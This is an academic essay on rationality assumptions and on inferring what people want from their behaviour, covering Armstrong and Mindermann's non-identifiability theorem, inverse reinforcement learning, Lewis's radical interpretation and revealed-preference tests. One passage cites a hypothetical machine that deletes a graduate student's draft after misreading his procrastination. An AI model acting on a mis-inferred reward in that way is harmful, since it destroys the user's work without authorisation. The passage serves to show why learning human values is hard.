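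Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, draws much the same distinctions as Quiggin but gives more attention to experiments. He distinguishes maximising utility from maximising payoffs, which are explicit rewards such as the money on offer in a game. Experimenters can test whether people maximise payoffs, and people often don't. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money would accept any positive offer, but Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that players in a range of cultures rarely reach the outcome that payoff maximisers would.

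Nobody can observe utility, so the same results don't refute the claim that players maximise it. If a player turns down a dollar because the offer was insulting, an economist can say that the player valued his honour more than the dollar.

Even choices that seem inconsistent can be reconciled with utility maximisation. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which no single ranking allows. Hodgson argues that the comparisons happened at different times or in different circumstances, so the Z ranked below Y may not be quite the same as the Z ranked above X. Likewise, a diner who switches from steak to fish may have just seen an alarming television report about mad cow disease. Because circumstances never repeat exactly, an economist can always explain an inconsistency this way.

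If he treats every dinner as a new situation, he can't use Monday's steak to predict Tuesday's order. Hodgson makes a related point about Gary Becker, who claimed to derive many predictions about human behaviour from standard rationality assumptions. Hodgson says those predictions always depended on further assumptions.

Quiggin says that Williamson retreats to a concept of rationality that is "tautologically true", but Hodgson denies that utility maximisation is a tautology. A triangle has three sides by definition, whereas people might not be maximising anything, even if no evidence could ever show it. Both can be right if they mean different things by "utility". If a person's utility function is just some function that fits her choices, she trivially maximises it. If it is something about her that exists apart from her choices and helps to explain them, she might fail to maximise it without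 anyone being able to tell.

### Must it be possible to violate a norm?

To conclude that the assumption of rationality is not normative because it is unfalsifiable, critics need the premise that it must be possible to violate a norm. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2008), the best-known recent defender of this premise, holds in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997) that imperatives address beings who may follow them or not. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, defends only the weaker, "logical" reading of the premise.

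Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, applies the assumption that people act rationally to the principle that they should maximise the satisfaction of their desires. Some defenders of this principle assume that people really want only what is consistent with their happiness. They have to say that a heroin addict doesn't really want heroin, and takes it because addiction has clouded his judgement about what he wants. Korsgaard compares him with someone who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar that she believes is vodka, an action that makes sense given her belief. If everyone who acts against his own happiness is only mistaken in this way, nobody ever violates the principle, judged by his own beliefs. Korsgaard concludes that the principle then merely describes how people's judgements affect what they do, and is not a principle of reason.

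On such a view, "you ought to see a dentist" means only that you would go if you understood your situation. The "ought" expresses an expectation, as in "he ought to be home by now", said of someone who left the office an hour ago. Korsgaard adds that behaviour isn't reasonable just because it is predictable. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, we wouldn't think that reason required it.

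She also warns about the word "interests". If a person's interests are defined as whatever she has reason to pursue, advising her to pursue them is redundant. "Maximise your reward" is just as empty if your reward is defined as whatever you maximise.

Philosophers disagree about why the linking premise should be true. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a dissertation, rejects two common grounds for it, Wittgenstein's ideas about rules and the moral importance of being able to do otherwise, and bases it instead on what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as the resentment we feel towards people who wrong us. This defends the premise for ethics, so applying it to Mira's bedtime would require showing that it extends to choices that wrong nobody else. Still, it is hard to see how a principle could guide her if she would comply with it whatever she did.

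The premise can also undermine principles that look far more secure than utility maximisation. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay uses it to argue that no norm of reason requires people to take the means to their ends. He tries to state such a norm and finds that he has to keep revising it. Suppose a man aims to give his wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by stealing it. Reason doesn't require him to steal, so the norm should require him either to take the necessary means or to give up the end. The norm also can't apply to everything a person wants. Someone could value world peace, believe that only slaughtering half the world's population would achieve it, and reasonably go on valuing peace without doing that.

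So the norm has to concern ends that a person is committed to. But the more commitment resembles pursuit, the harder it is to be committed to an end without pursuing it. Finlay concludes that no version of the norm both demands something reasonable and can be violated. One could argue that Mira had dropped her plan to stop by 22:00, so she violated nothing. But that argument concerns only what she intended. Finlay allows that people have desires they don't pursue, so her actions at 22:00 needn't settle what she wanted.

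### Whose reward function is it?

If Mira's reward function is defined as whatever her behaviour maximises, then, given the linking premise, the rationality assumption cannot serve as a norm. The function changes to fit whatever she does, so the norm fails even Lavin's undemanding test.

No behaviour can count as a mistake if the researcher chooses a new reward function to fit it each time. Suppose instead that the researcher assigns a reward of 1 to everything Mira did on Monday and then keeps the function fixed. If Mira closes the app at 22:00 on Tuesday instead of continuing to watch, she earns less reward than she could have, so error is possible. (A fixed function rules out error only if it gives every action the same reward.) But this function only records Monday's habits, and Mira has no reason to follow it.

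Now suppose that Mira has a reward function of her own, whether or not anyone can discover it. Each step is worth 1 to her with the app closed and 0 with it open, so always continuing is worth 0 and stopping is worth 9. If she always continues, a researcher who sees only her behaviour can still choose R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0 and report that she got the full 10.

The proof shows that every policy is optimal under some reward function, but it doesn't show that the person has that reward function.

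Fix makes the same point with arithmetic. Given 36 and 18, the answer 2 is correct if you are dividing and wrong if you are adding. A teacher who sees only the 2 can't tell which the pupil was doing. He could mark every such answer correct by assuming the pupil was dividing, but a pupil who was adding would still have made a mistake.

The kind of error Mira made depends on her beliefs. If she wrongly thought that the next video would be worth more to her than sleep, she is like the woman with the vinegar. She lost out, but she did what was best given what she believed, so she didn't violate the rationality assumption. If she knew that stopping was worth more to her and carried on anyway, she did violate it. An observer can always attribute the false belief to her, or a taste for late nights, but he can't tell from her behaviour alone whether he is right.

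If Mira does have a reward function of her own, her behaviour isn't enough evidence to identify it, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help her. A designer who can't tell whether R₁ or R₂ is larger doesn't know whether to lock the app or line up another video, and his task is even harder if he can't assume that she is good at getting what she wants. Mira may know more than he does, because she has evidence besides her behaviour, but she can also be wrong about what she wants.

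Critics can still deny that Mira has a reward function of her own. Gul and Pesendorfer's view of utility as a summary of choices rules one out. Others might say that what she wants changes so much between noon, 22:00 and the next morning that no single function counts as hers. If these critics are right, there may be no fact about whether she failed to maximise it. But they would need to support their claim with an account of what it is to want something, because the proof that some reward function always fits is equally compatible with her having one of her own.

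## What can be inferred if people are not assumed to be rational?

If a researcher stops assuming that Mira is good at getting what she wants, he can't infer anything about what she wants from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in a few lines. They also argued, more surprisingly, that preferring simple explanations to complicated ones doesn't help.

Their setup models a person as having a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A fully rational planner turns R into a policy that maximises it. Other planners might look only one step ahead or exaggerate the chance of bad luck. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as π specifies. Each compatible pair is a decomposition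 of the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the researcher's job as easy as they can by supposing that he already knows Mira's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she never faces. He only has to find the right decomposition.

### Every reward function fits every policy

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The researcher can therefore pick any reward function and choose a planner to fit the behaviour, whereas in the proof that any behaviour can be made to look rational, he kept the planner fixed and chose the reward function.

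Even when people are rational, their behaviour doesn't fully determine their reward function. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes none of their choices. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that only a term that depends on the state remains undetermined if a person's choices follow a form of Boltzmann rationality that takes future rewards into account, and the researcher knows how she discounts those rewards and where her actions lead. This term is rather like a bonus that she gets on entering a state and loses on leaving it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that watching her in two sufficiently different environments leaves only a constant undetermined.

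With an unknown planner, no number of environments is enough, because a planner that ignores rewards can contain an instruction for every environment.

A designer who acts on the wrong reward function may do a lot of harm. His loss, which computer scientists call "regret", is the difference between the most reward any policy could have earned and what his policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which shows that, whatever policy the designer follows, some reward function makes his loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

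Whichever policy the designer chooses, he could lose at least half of the largest possible loss. Let M be that largest loss and R the reward function with which it occurs, so that M is the gap between the best and worst policies for R. If the designer's policy falls in the lower half of that gap, he loses at least M/2 when R is the true reward function. If it falls in the upper half, he loses at least M/2 when the true reward function is −R, because −R reverses the ranking of the policies.

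Suppose rewards in the two-state model of Mira's app are limited to between −1 and 1. If an open app is worth −1 to her at each step and a closed one 1, locking it is worth 8 and leaving it open permanently is worth −10. With the signs reversed, locking it is worth −8 and leaving it open is worth 10. A designer who guesses wrong loses 18, and one who tosses a coin loses 9 on average in either case. The theorem shows that Mira's behaviour can't rule out this worst case, but it doesn't show that this case is likely.

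### Four accounts of Mira's evening

Suppose Mira is impatient but values sleep. Her planner counts whatever happens now in full and whatever happens later at half its value. Watching from 22:00 to 23:00 gives her 6 units of enjoyment, and the tiredness it causes the next day takes away 10. At noon both are in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and sets the reminder. At 22:00 the enjoyment is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and keeps watching. By 23:00 the videos are duller. Another hour would give her only 4 units and would make her just as tired, so she stops. The next day she looks back, compares 6 with 10, and says she regrets it.

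This differs from the impatience of someone with a low discount factor γ. With a constant γ, the enjoyment and the tiredness keep the same relative weights as the evening approaches, so Mira would make the choice at 22:00 that she planned at noon.

The impatient planner and these rewards together give a policy for every situation Mira could be in. Other decompositions give exactly the same policy:

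| Planner | Reward function | What would be best for her |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient | Values sleep above the extra hour | Closing the app at 22:00 |
| Rational | Fond of watching until 23:00, and of everything else she does | Exactly what she did |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst option | Averse to watching until 23:00, and to everything else she does | Anything else |
| Indifferent, producing the same policy whatever the rewards | Any at all | Depends entirely on the reward function chosen |

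No further choice of Mira's can separate the four accounts, because they agree about everything she would choose. Suppose that at noon the designer offers her a lock that will close the app at 22:00 and that she can't undo. If she is impatient but values sleep, she accepts, since at noon she still prefers sleep. Her acceptance also fits the account on which she is rational and fond of watching. Her policy already included her answer to such an offer, so on that account she is fond of accepting locks too.

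It sounds contrived to explain a woman's behavior by saying that she is rational and loves both watching until 23:00 and locks that prevent it. Scientists usually prefer simpler explanations.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million nines in a row are simple by this measure because a short program can print them, while a million random digits usually aren't.

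They call three decompositions degenerate. One combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines the reward function from the earlier proof, which gives 1 for whatever the policy does, with a "greedy" planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The last is the greedy pair with a minus sign in front of both parts, so that the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Their argument then goes like this:

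1. Take the simplest pair compatible with Mira's policy. A short program can recover the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward function.
2. Another short program can build any of the degenerate pairs from the policy, since each is little more than the policy itself.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
4. Now take the true pair, (p, R), and reverse both signs. The planner −p does with any reward function what p does with its negative, so the signs cancel and (−p, −R) gives the same policy. A pair with exactly the opposite reward function is therefore about as simple as the true one.
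5. The true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones.

They prove steps 1 to 4 for any programming language in which the operations involved take only short programs. Step 5 is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. (They speak of a "reasonable" pair, one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, since nobody has the true pair to inspect.)

The proved steps do not rule out using simplicity to find the true pair. Each degenerate pair has to contain Mira's policy, and the shortest description of that policy may be her true planner applied to her true reward function. The true pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer.

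Armstrong and Mindermann offer three reasons to doubt this. One is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how much of each offer was bias. But this shows only that the decomposition is complex, and Mira's policy is complex too.

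Their second reason is better. A reasonable decomposition includes information that the policy lacks, namely which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. A program that produces both the policy and a detailed list of mistakes must be longer than one that produces the policy alone, unless the list follows from the policy in some simple way. Their last reason is that people have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for a very long time and haven't found one. That is some evidence, though physicists haven't found a final theory either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

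The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the sign-reversed pair is a serious problem. Which pair has the shorter program depends on the programming language. If the minus signs take up extra space, the true pair is shorter, and even a small difference matters. On the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so ten extra bits would favour the true pair by about a thousand to one. But engineers often write costs instead of rewards and minimise them, and a language designed for them might have a shorter program for the planner that picks the lowest number. Since such a difference comes from the choice of language, it is not evidence about Mira.

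Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that measuring complexity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. They also consider limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward function alone, which doesn't help either because some degenerate pairs have almost all of their complexity in the other part.

### Assumptions that choose between decompositions

In everyday life, we often agree about what other people want and where they go wrong. The theorem applies to us as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observation or from a preference for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, and we use them to choose between decompositions that no behaviour can distinguish.

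Armstrong has suggested assuming that what people feel and say when they regret something carries information about their reward function. In his example, someone would say she was happy to receive a sword as a present but unhappy to receive an iPhone. On this assumption, she values the sword more than the phone. She could still be anti-rational if she wanted the sword and also wanted to lie about it, but failed. If she also goes to some trouble to get swords, however, the simplest explanation consistent with the assumption is that she is rational about getting them.

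The assumption favours the account in which Mira is impatient but values sleep, and rules out the one in which she is rational and got what she wanted. But people also express regret out of politeness or habit, and Mira may have done so because her partner was annoyed. To apply the assumption, we have to know when regret is sincere, and a full account of that might be as complicated as the biases the assumption was meant to identify. A designer who relied only on this assumption might also try to stop Mira regretting her late nights instead of helping her to sleep.

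We could instead rely on the judgements of irrationality that most people share. Almost everyone thinks that the shoppers influenced by their social security numbers made a mistake, not that they value paying prices that resemble those numbers. Most people would probably say that Mira gave in to temptation. But people don't agree about every case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of choices between gambles in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

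A third approach is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, matching his bet so that they compare cards, or fold and lose the hand.

Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. The programs that might produce her decision differ, however. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a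 half. If we could read the program, we could tell what she wants, as long as the variable that seems to represent the cards really does represent them. If Alice is human, we would have to find out what the equivalent parts of her brain represent.

Reading the program isn't always enough to tell what an agent wants, as Armstrong showed with a much simpler agent in an earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. The agent presses button 0 until an observer presses a button marked X, then presses button 1 until the observer presses X again, and so on. It might want to press button 0, in which case X is like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, in which case X is like being freed from a social obligation. Or X might change which button it enjoys. We know everything about how this agent works and still can't tell which account is right.

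Armstrong points out that a normative assumption can be simple even if the reward function it picks out is complex. For example, a program could search an agent's code for one part that assigns a number to each history and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, and can confirm that the agent really acts this way, it reports the first part as the reward function. Otherwise it reports zero. This program could be a few pages long and still find a reward function that fills a library. But it would report zero for a human brain, so Armstrong hopes for a more complicated version with many built-in assumptions about how people work.

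Philosophers had faced a similar problem long before. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis proposes six constraints:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our lights, with allowances for his evidence and upbringing.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out as maximising expected utility.
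- Truthfulness: he takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully in his language.
- Generativity: his language has rules that one can state finitely, and preferably simply.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Charity is Lewis's version of Davidson's principle, and it covers desires as well as beliefs. In Mira's case, Rationalization excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners. Charity excludes a desire to do whatever she happens to do, because nobody else seems to have one. Truthfulness and Manifestation give weight to what she said the next day, which supports the account on which she values sleep. But Rationalization counts against that account, because on it she had no good reason to keep watching at 22:00.

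Lewis expected conflicts like this. He requires people to fit the constraints only "more or less", and he accepts that several compromises may be equally good when nothing fits perfectly, as in his example of a compulsive thief's confused desires. But he refuses to accept that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that some constraint was missing.

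Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not threaten this view, because it shows how many interpretations are possible with none of Lewis's constraints in place, and Lewis never claimed that behaviour and simplicity would be enough. Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that several common objections to Lewis rest on misunderstandings of how his theory is supposed to work. Lewis himself revised one part of the theory in postscripts published in 1983, where he called his statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" because Karl belongs to a kind of creature and is not a unique being.

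### Learning the planner from examples

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still finishes late because he underestimated the work. A machine that attributed his behaviour to impatience might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

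So they tried to have a machine learn the planner from data, assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because someone who always minimises the reverse of her reward function also plans consistently. They therefore tested two further assumptions. One version of their method starts from the assumption that the person is close to rational, and the other assumes that the researcher already knows what she wants in some tasks.

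Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated agents that moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal and others were biased, for example impatient or overconfident. They also simulated each kind with Boltzmann noise in its choices. The method had 8,000 examples of behaviour. The version with known rewards learned the planner from 7,000 of these and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. They scored each inferred reward function by the true reward that an optimal planner would earn by following it, as a percentage of the maximum.

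On average, the version with some known rewards scored 89.5% and the version that started close to rational scored 86.4%. Assuming that every agent was Boltzmann-rational scored 79.7%, and assuming that every agent was optimal scored 67.0%. The version that learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, with no starting assumption, scored 2.6%. As the theorem would lead one to expect, this version learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, even though it was the best at predicting what they would do. For optimal agents in new grids, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started close to rational.

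Shah and colleagues found the method disappointing overall, because the inaccuracy of the neural network they used as a planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. For optimal agents without noise, an exact planner scored 98%, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. But the case for pessimism depends on the agents. The exact planner treated every agent as optimal, and it scored below 9% on agents that were optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. None of the agents were people, so the experiment can't show how close people are to being rational.

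A bias can even help a researcher infer rewards from someone's choices. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and rewards in two directions. A rational person avoids the hole wherever the larger reward is, so the researcher learns nothing about the rewards from her choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a researcher who knows she is an optimist can tell where it is.

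More recent work weakens the assumption of rationality but does not drop it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what to do and whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, her behaviour reveals only which action she prefers in each state, not how she ranks the others. Further assumptions, such as Boltzmann rationality, give stronger guarantees, but the paper notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which people don't. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward function that leads to roughly the same behaviour as the true one, and still assumes that some players are close to optimal.

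Economists sometimes start from known rewards instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a server who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. If we accept that servers want to win, we can infer their beliefs from their choices. We have no such score for Mira's evening. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of an agent's model of the world remains uncertain even after we observe its behaviour, so even a researcher who knew Mira's rewards might not know what she would do if circumstances changed.

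### Do the assumptions define what someone wants?

No observation can confirm a normative assumption, so Armstrong concludes that the assumption is part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a way of discovering one she already had. We can judge for ourselves whether regret gives a good definition of what Mira wants, but on his view there is no further fact that would make the definition correct.

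The theorem doesn't establish this, because it shows only that behaviour can't settle what Mira wants. Perhaps something else does, such as how her decisions come about. Armstrong's treatment of regret is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He accepts that someone who thanks a relative for a dull present may not mean it. If what people said about their presents defined what they wanted, that person would have to want the present. He could reply that we are using one normative assumption, our judgement about when people are sincere, to correct another. But it is hard to see why we should prefer that judgement unless it is more likely to be right about the person.

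Lewis also thought that his constraints define what beliefs and desires are, but he didn't think we were free to choose the constraints. They come from the common-sense theory of persons that everyone already uses, and he said that replacing that theory would change the subject. This seems a better account of why we dismiss the anti-rational Mira so quickly. If she has spent her life skilfully avoiding something, we have no reason to say that she wants it.

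Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". But if Mira wants sleep more than videos, that is a fact about her, and so another "is". A normative assumption can fix a reward function that she might fail to maximise, so that the extra hour can count as a mistake. It doesn't follow that she has any reason to care about that function. She might well care about her own regret, but if a brain scan showed that her neurons were maximising some number, she could reasonably ask why that number should matter to her.

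## Which restrictions make the assumption testable, and are they normative?

Researchers can always find a reward function that fits a person's behaviour if they may reward the acts they want to explain. If they give up this freedom, the rationality assumption can turn out to be false. For example, they can require the reward to depend only on outcomes (what the person ends up with) and to stay the same from one situation to the next.

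### Phone and laptop

Suppose Mira chooses an hour of videos over an hour of sleep when she has her phone, but chooses the sleep when she has her laptop. If videos and sleep are the only outcomes, the first choice implies that videos have the higher reward and the second implies that sleep does, so no assignment of rewards fits both choices.

Equal rewards would fit Mira's choices, because either choice is rational for someone who is indifferent. The researcher can check whether she is indifferent by offering her ten cents to make the opposite choice. If she likes money and is indifferent, she'll take it. If she refuses on both devices, no stable reward function over these outcomes fits her.

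He can still keep the assumption by relaxing a restriction. He can let the reward change with the situation and say that videos are worth more to her whenever she is holding a phone. Or he can count the device as part of the outcome, so that watching on a phone in bed differs from watching on a laptop at a desk. Her choices then fit a ranking with phone videos first, sleep second and laptop videos last.

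That ranking may well be right, and he can test it because it implies that she would choose phone videos over laptop videos. If she doesn't, he can draw another distinction, such as the battery level. He will never run out of distinctions because, as Hodgson observed, circumstances never repeat exactly. So the restriction to outcomes makes the assumption testable only if he decides in advance which differences between outcomes count.

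### Revealed preference

Economists have worked out this kind of test for shopping. Paul Samuelson pioneered revealed preference theory in 1938 as a way to infer what consumers prefer from what they buy. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. In symbols, bundle xⁱ is directly revealed preferred to bundle xʲ if

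pⁱ · xⁱ ≥ pⁱ · xʲ

Here pⁱ is the list of prices when she bought xⁱ, and multiplying pⁱ by a bundle gives what that bundle costs at those prices. A bundle is also revealed preferred to another if a chain of such purchases connects them.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions along these chains. If bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B, she must never buy B when A would have cost strictly less.

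Suppose a buyer spends 9 on fruit on each of two days. The table gives the cost of two bundles at each day's prices.

| Bundle | Day 1: apples cost 2, pears cost 1 | Day 2: apples cost 1, pears cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apples and 1 pear | 9 (she buys this) | 6 |
| 1 apple and 4 pears | 6 | 9 (she buys this) |

On each day she pays 9 for one bundle although the other costs only 6, so she violates the axiom. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits her choices. On day 1 she could have bought 2 apples and 5 pears for 9, which is more of both fruits than 1 apple and 4 pears. She bought 4 apples and 1 pear instead, so she must prefer that bundle to 1 apple and 4 pears. On day 2 she could have bought 5 apples and 2 pears for 9, so by the same reasoning she must have the opposite preference.

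Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if they all fit some utility function in which the buyer always wants more of something. The condition that she always wants more is needed because a constant utility function fits every purchase. With this condition, an economist can test whether someone maximises utility without knowing anything else about what she wants.

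Most people violate the axiom at least slightly if they make enough choices, so economists also measure by how much. Afriat's efficiency index shrinks every budget by the same factor e, and counts xⁱ as directly revealed preferred to xʲ only if

e · pⁱ · xⁱ ≥ pⁱ · xʲ

The index is the largest e, between 0 and 1, at which the contradictions disappear. On each day, the fruit buyer's budget of 9 shrinks to 9e, and the bundle she turned down costs 6. If e is more than 2/3, that bundle still costs less than the shrunken budget, so the contradiction remains. At 2/3 it costs exactly as much, so her index is 2/3. This means, roughly, that she wastes up to a third of her money.

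A perfect score of 1 describes only the choices that someone has already made. Blume and Easley (2007), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Rationality*, point out that if a preference is just another way of writing down choices, we can't infer from someone's past consistency what she would choose from a new set of options. To predict that, economists have to assume that she has a preference that doesn't depend on the options or the context. They usually assume this, even when they say that rationality is only consistency.

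### How hard is the test to pass?

A buyer sometimes satisfies the axiom whatever she buys. This happens, for example, when prices stay the same, her income rises, and she spends all of it each time. Her new bundle then costs more than her old income, so her earlier choice cannot reveal that she prefers the old bundle to the new one.

A buyer could fail the test over the two days of fruit shopping, but this is unlikely. Suppose she can buy fractions of a fruit and picks a random point on each day's budget line. One third of the points on each line lie within the other day's budget. She violates the axiom only if she lands on such a point on both days, which happens one time in nine. So eight out of nine people who choose at random would look like utility maximisers. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by how often people who choose at random would fail it. Adding more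 budget lines that cross increases a test's power.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used consistency with utility maximisation to measure the quality of people's decisions. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, and gave each of them 25 problems. In each problem, the subject divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from problem to problem. In one, she might be able to have 50 points in the first account, 100 in the second, or a mixture. At the end, the computer picked one problem at random and paid her €0.25 for each point she had earned in it.

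The average index was 0.881, so removing a typical subject's contradictions meant shrinking budgets by about 12%. In an earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though those subjects faced a harder test because they had 50 problems. In the Dutch sample, the average was 3.3 percentage points lower for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, and 5.1 points lower for older people than for younger ones.

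People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier. Among 517 households, those whose finances were run by someone scoring one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15% to 19%. The estimate isn't very precise, but it hardly changed when Choi and colleagues also adjusted for measures of risk tolerance, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live.

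This is good evidence that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence that consistency makes people wealthier, because managing money may also give them practice at this sort of problem. Even if it does, this doesn't show that people ought to be consistent, because never giving presents probably makes people wealthier too, and that doesn't mean they ought to stop giving them.

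A low score doesn't always mean that someone has made a mistake, either. As possible causes, Choi and colleagues mention slips with the mouse and simple rules that save effort, but also unobserved factors that affect what a person wants. Her choices can still satisfy the axiom if such a factor stays fixed throughout, but may violate it if the factor varies. Mira's device is such a factor for a researcher who sees only that she sometimes chooses videos and sometimes sleep.

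### Observing someone in several environments

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers can get a similar test by observing the same person in more than one environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that she behaves optimally in each one and that her rewards depend only on the state she is in. The researcher can change where her actions lead, but the states and rewards stay the same. Each environment adds a set of inequalities like Ng and Russell's, and her true reward function has to satisfy all of them.

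A constant reward fits a person's behavior in every environment the researcher tries, and he can't learn the scale of her rewards or where zero lies. But Amin and Singh show that if he can design the environments freely, he can learn everything else about her rewards to any precision he likes.

Suppose the states are sleeping, watching videos and lying awake. The researcher first lets Mira choose between them in pairs, and finds that she likes sleeping most and lying awake least. He sets the rewards for these at 1 and 0. He then lets her choose between watching videos forever and a gamble that gives her a 50% chance of sleeping forever and otherwise leaves her lying awake forever. If she takes the gamble, watching is worth at most 0.5 to her, and he next tries a gamble with a 25% chance of sleep. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so after ten choices he knows the value of watching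 to within about a thousandth. He can run the same search for many states at once, which is why the number of environments he needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Nobody could set Mira such choices, and Amin and Singh agree that this much control is unrealistic. They also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares, where rewards ranged from 0 to 10. When the experimenter observed the agent in just one maze, even the best method they tried misestimated the reward for at least one square by more than 5.

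Later work allows for noisy choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider someone who follows the forward-looking form of Boltzmann rationality. If there are 10 states and 3 actions, she has a reward for each action in each state, or 30 in all. Her policy has only 20 independent probabilities, because the three in each state add up to 1. So 10 numbers remain undetermined, and any policy that gives every action some chance fits some set of rewards. Observing her policy in a second, sufficiently different environment determines the rewards except for a constant, and so does observing it in the same environment when she discounts the future at a different rate.

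The second environment also makes the assumption testable. The researcher now has 40 probabilities to explain and, apart from the constant, only 29 numbers to explain them with. Most sets of 40 probabilities won't fit any reward function, so if Mira's fit one, that is evidence that she has stable rewards of this kind.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for when two environments differ enough for Mira's choices to show what she wants. A researcher can check this condition if he knows where her actions lead in each environment. The paper also shows that no number of environments is enough if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of anything else. Mira may love sunshine or be indifferent to it, but she can't affect the weather, so her choices need not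 show how much she enjoys sunshine.

Researchers mostly want to identify rewards to predict what someone will do when circumstances change. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that doing this exactly is unrealistic with limited data. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the data needed by choosing the environments carefully. Their method tries each available environment in turn, then returns to those from which it can still learn most. In their experiments it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. They assume that the person is optimal apart from a known amount of noise. If she isn't, the error grows in proportion to how far she falls short.

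All of these results depend on knowing how the person's rewards lead to her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that more environments need not help if the planner is unknown. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that no simple model of how people's rewards lead to their behaviour will ever be fully accurate. So if no reward function fits Mira's behaviour, her rewards may vary, or the researcher may just have the wrong planner.

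### Is inconsistency a mistake?

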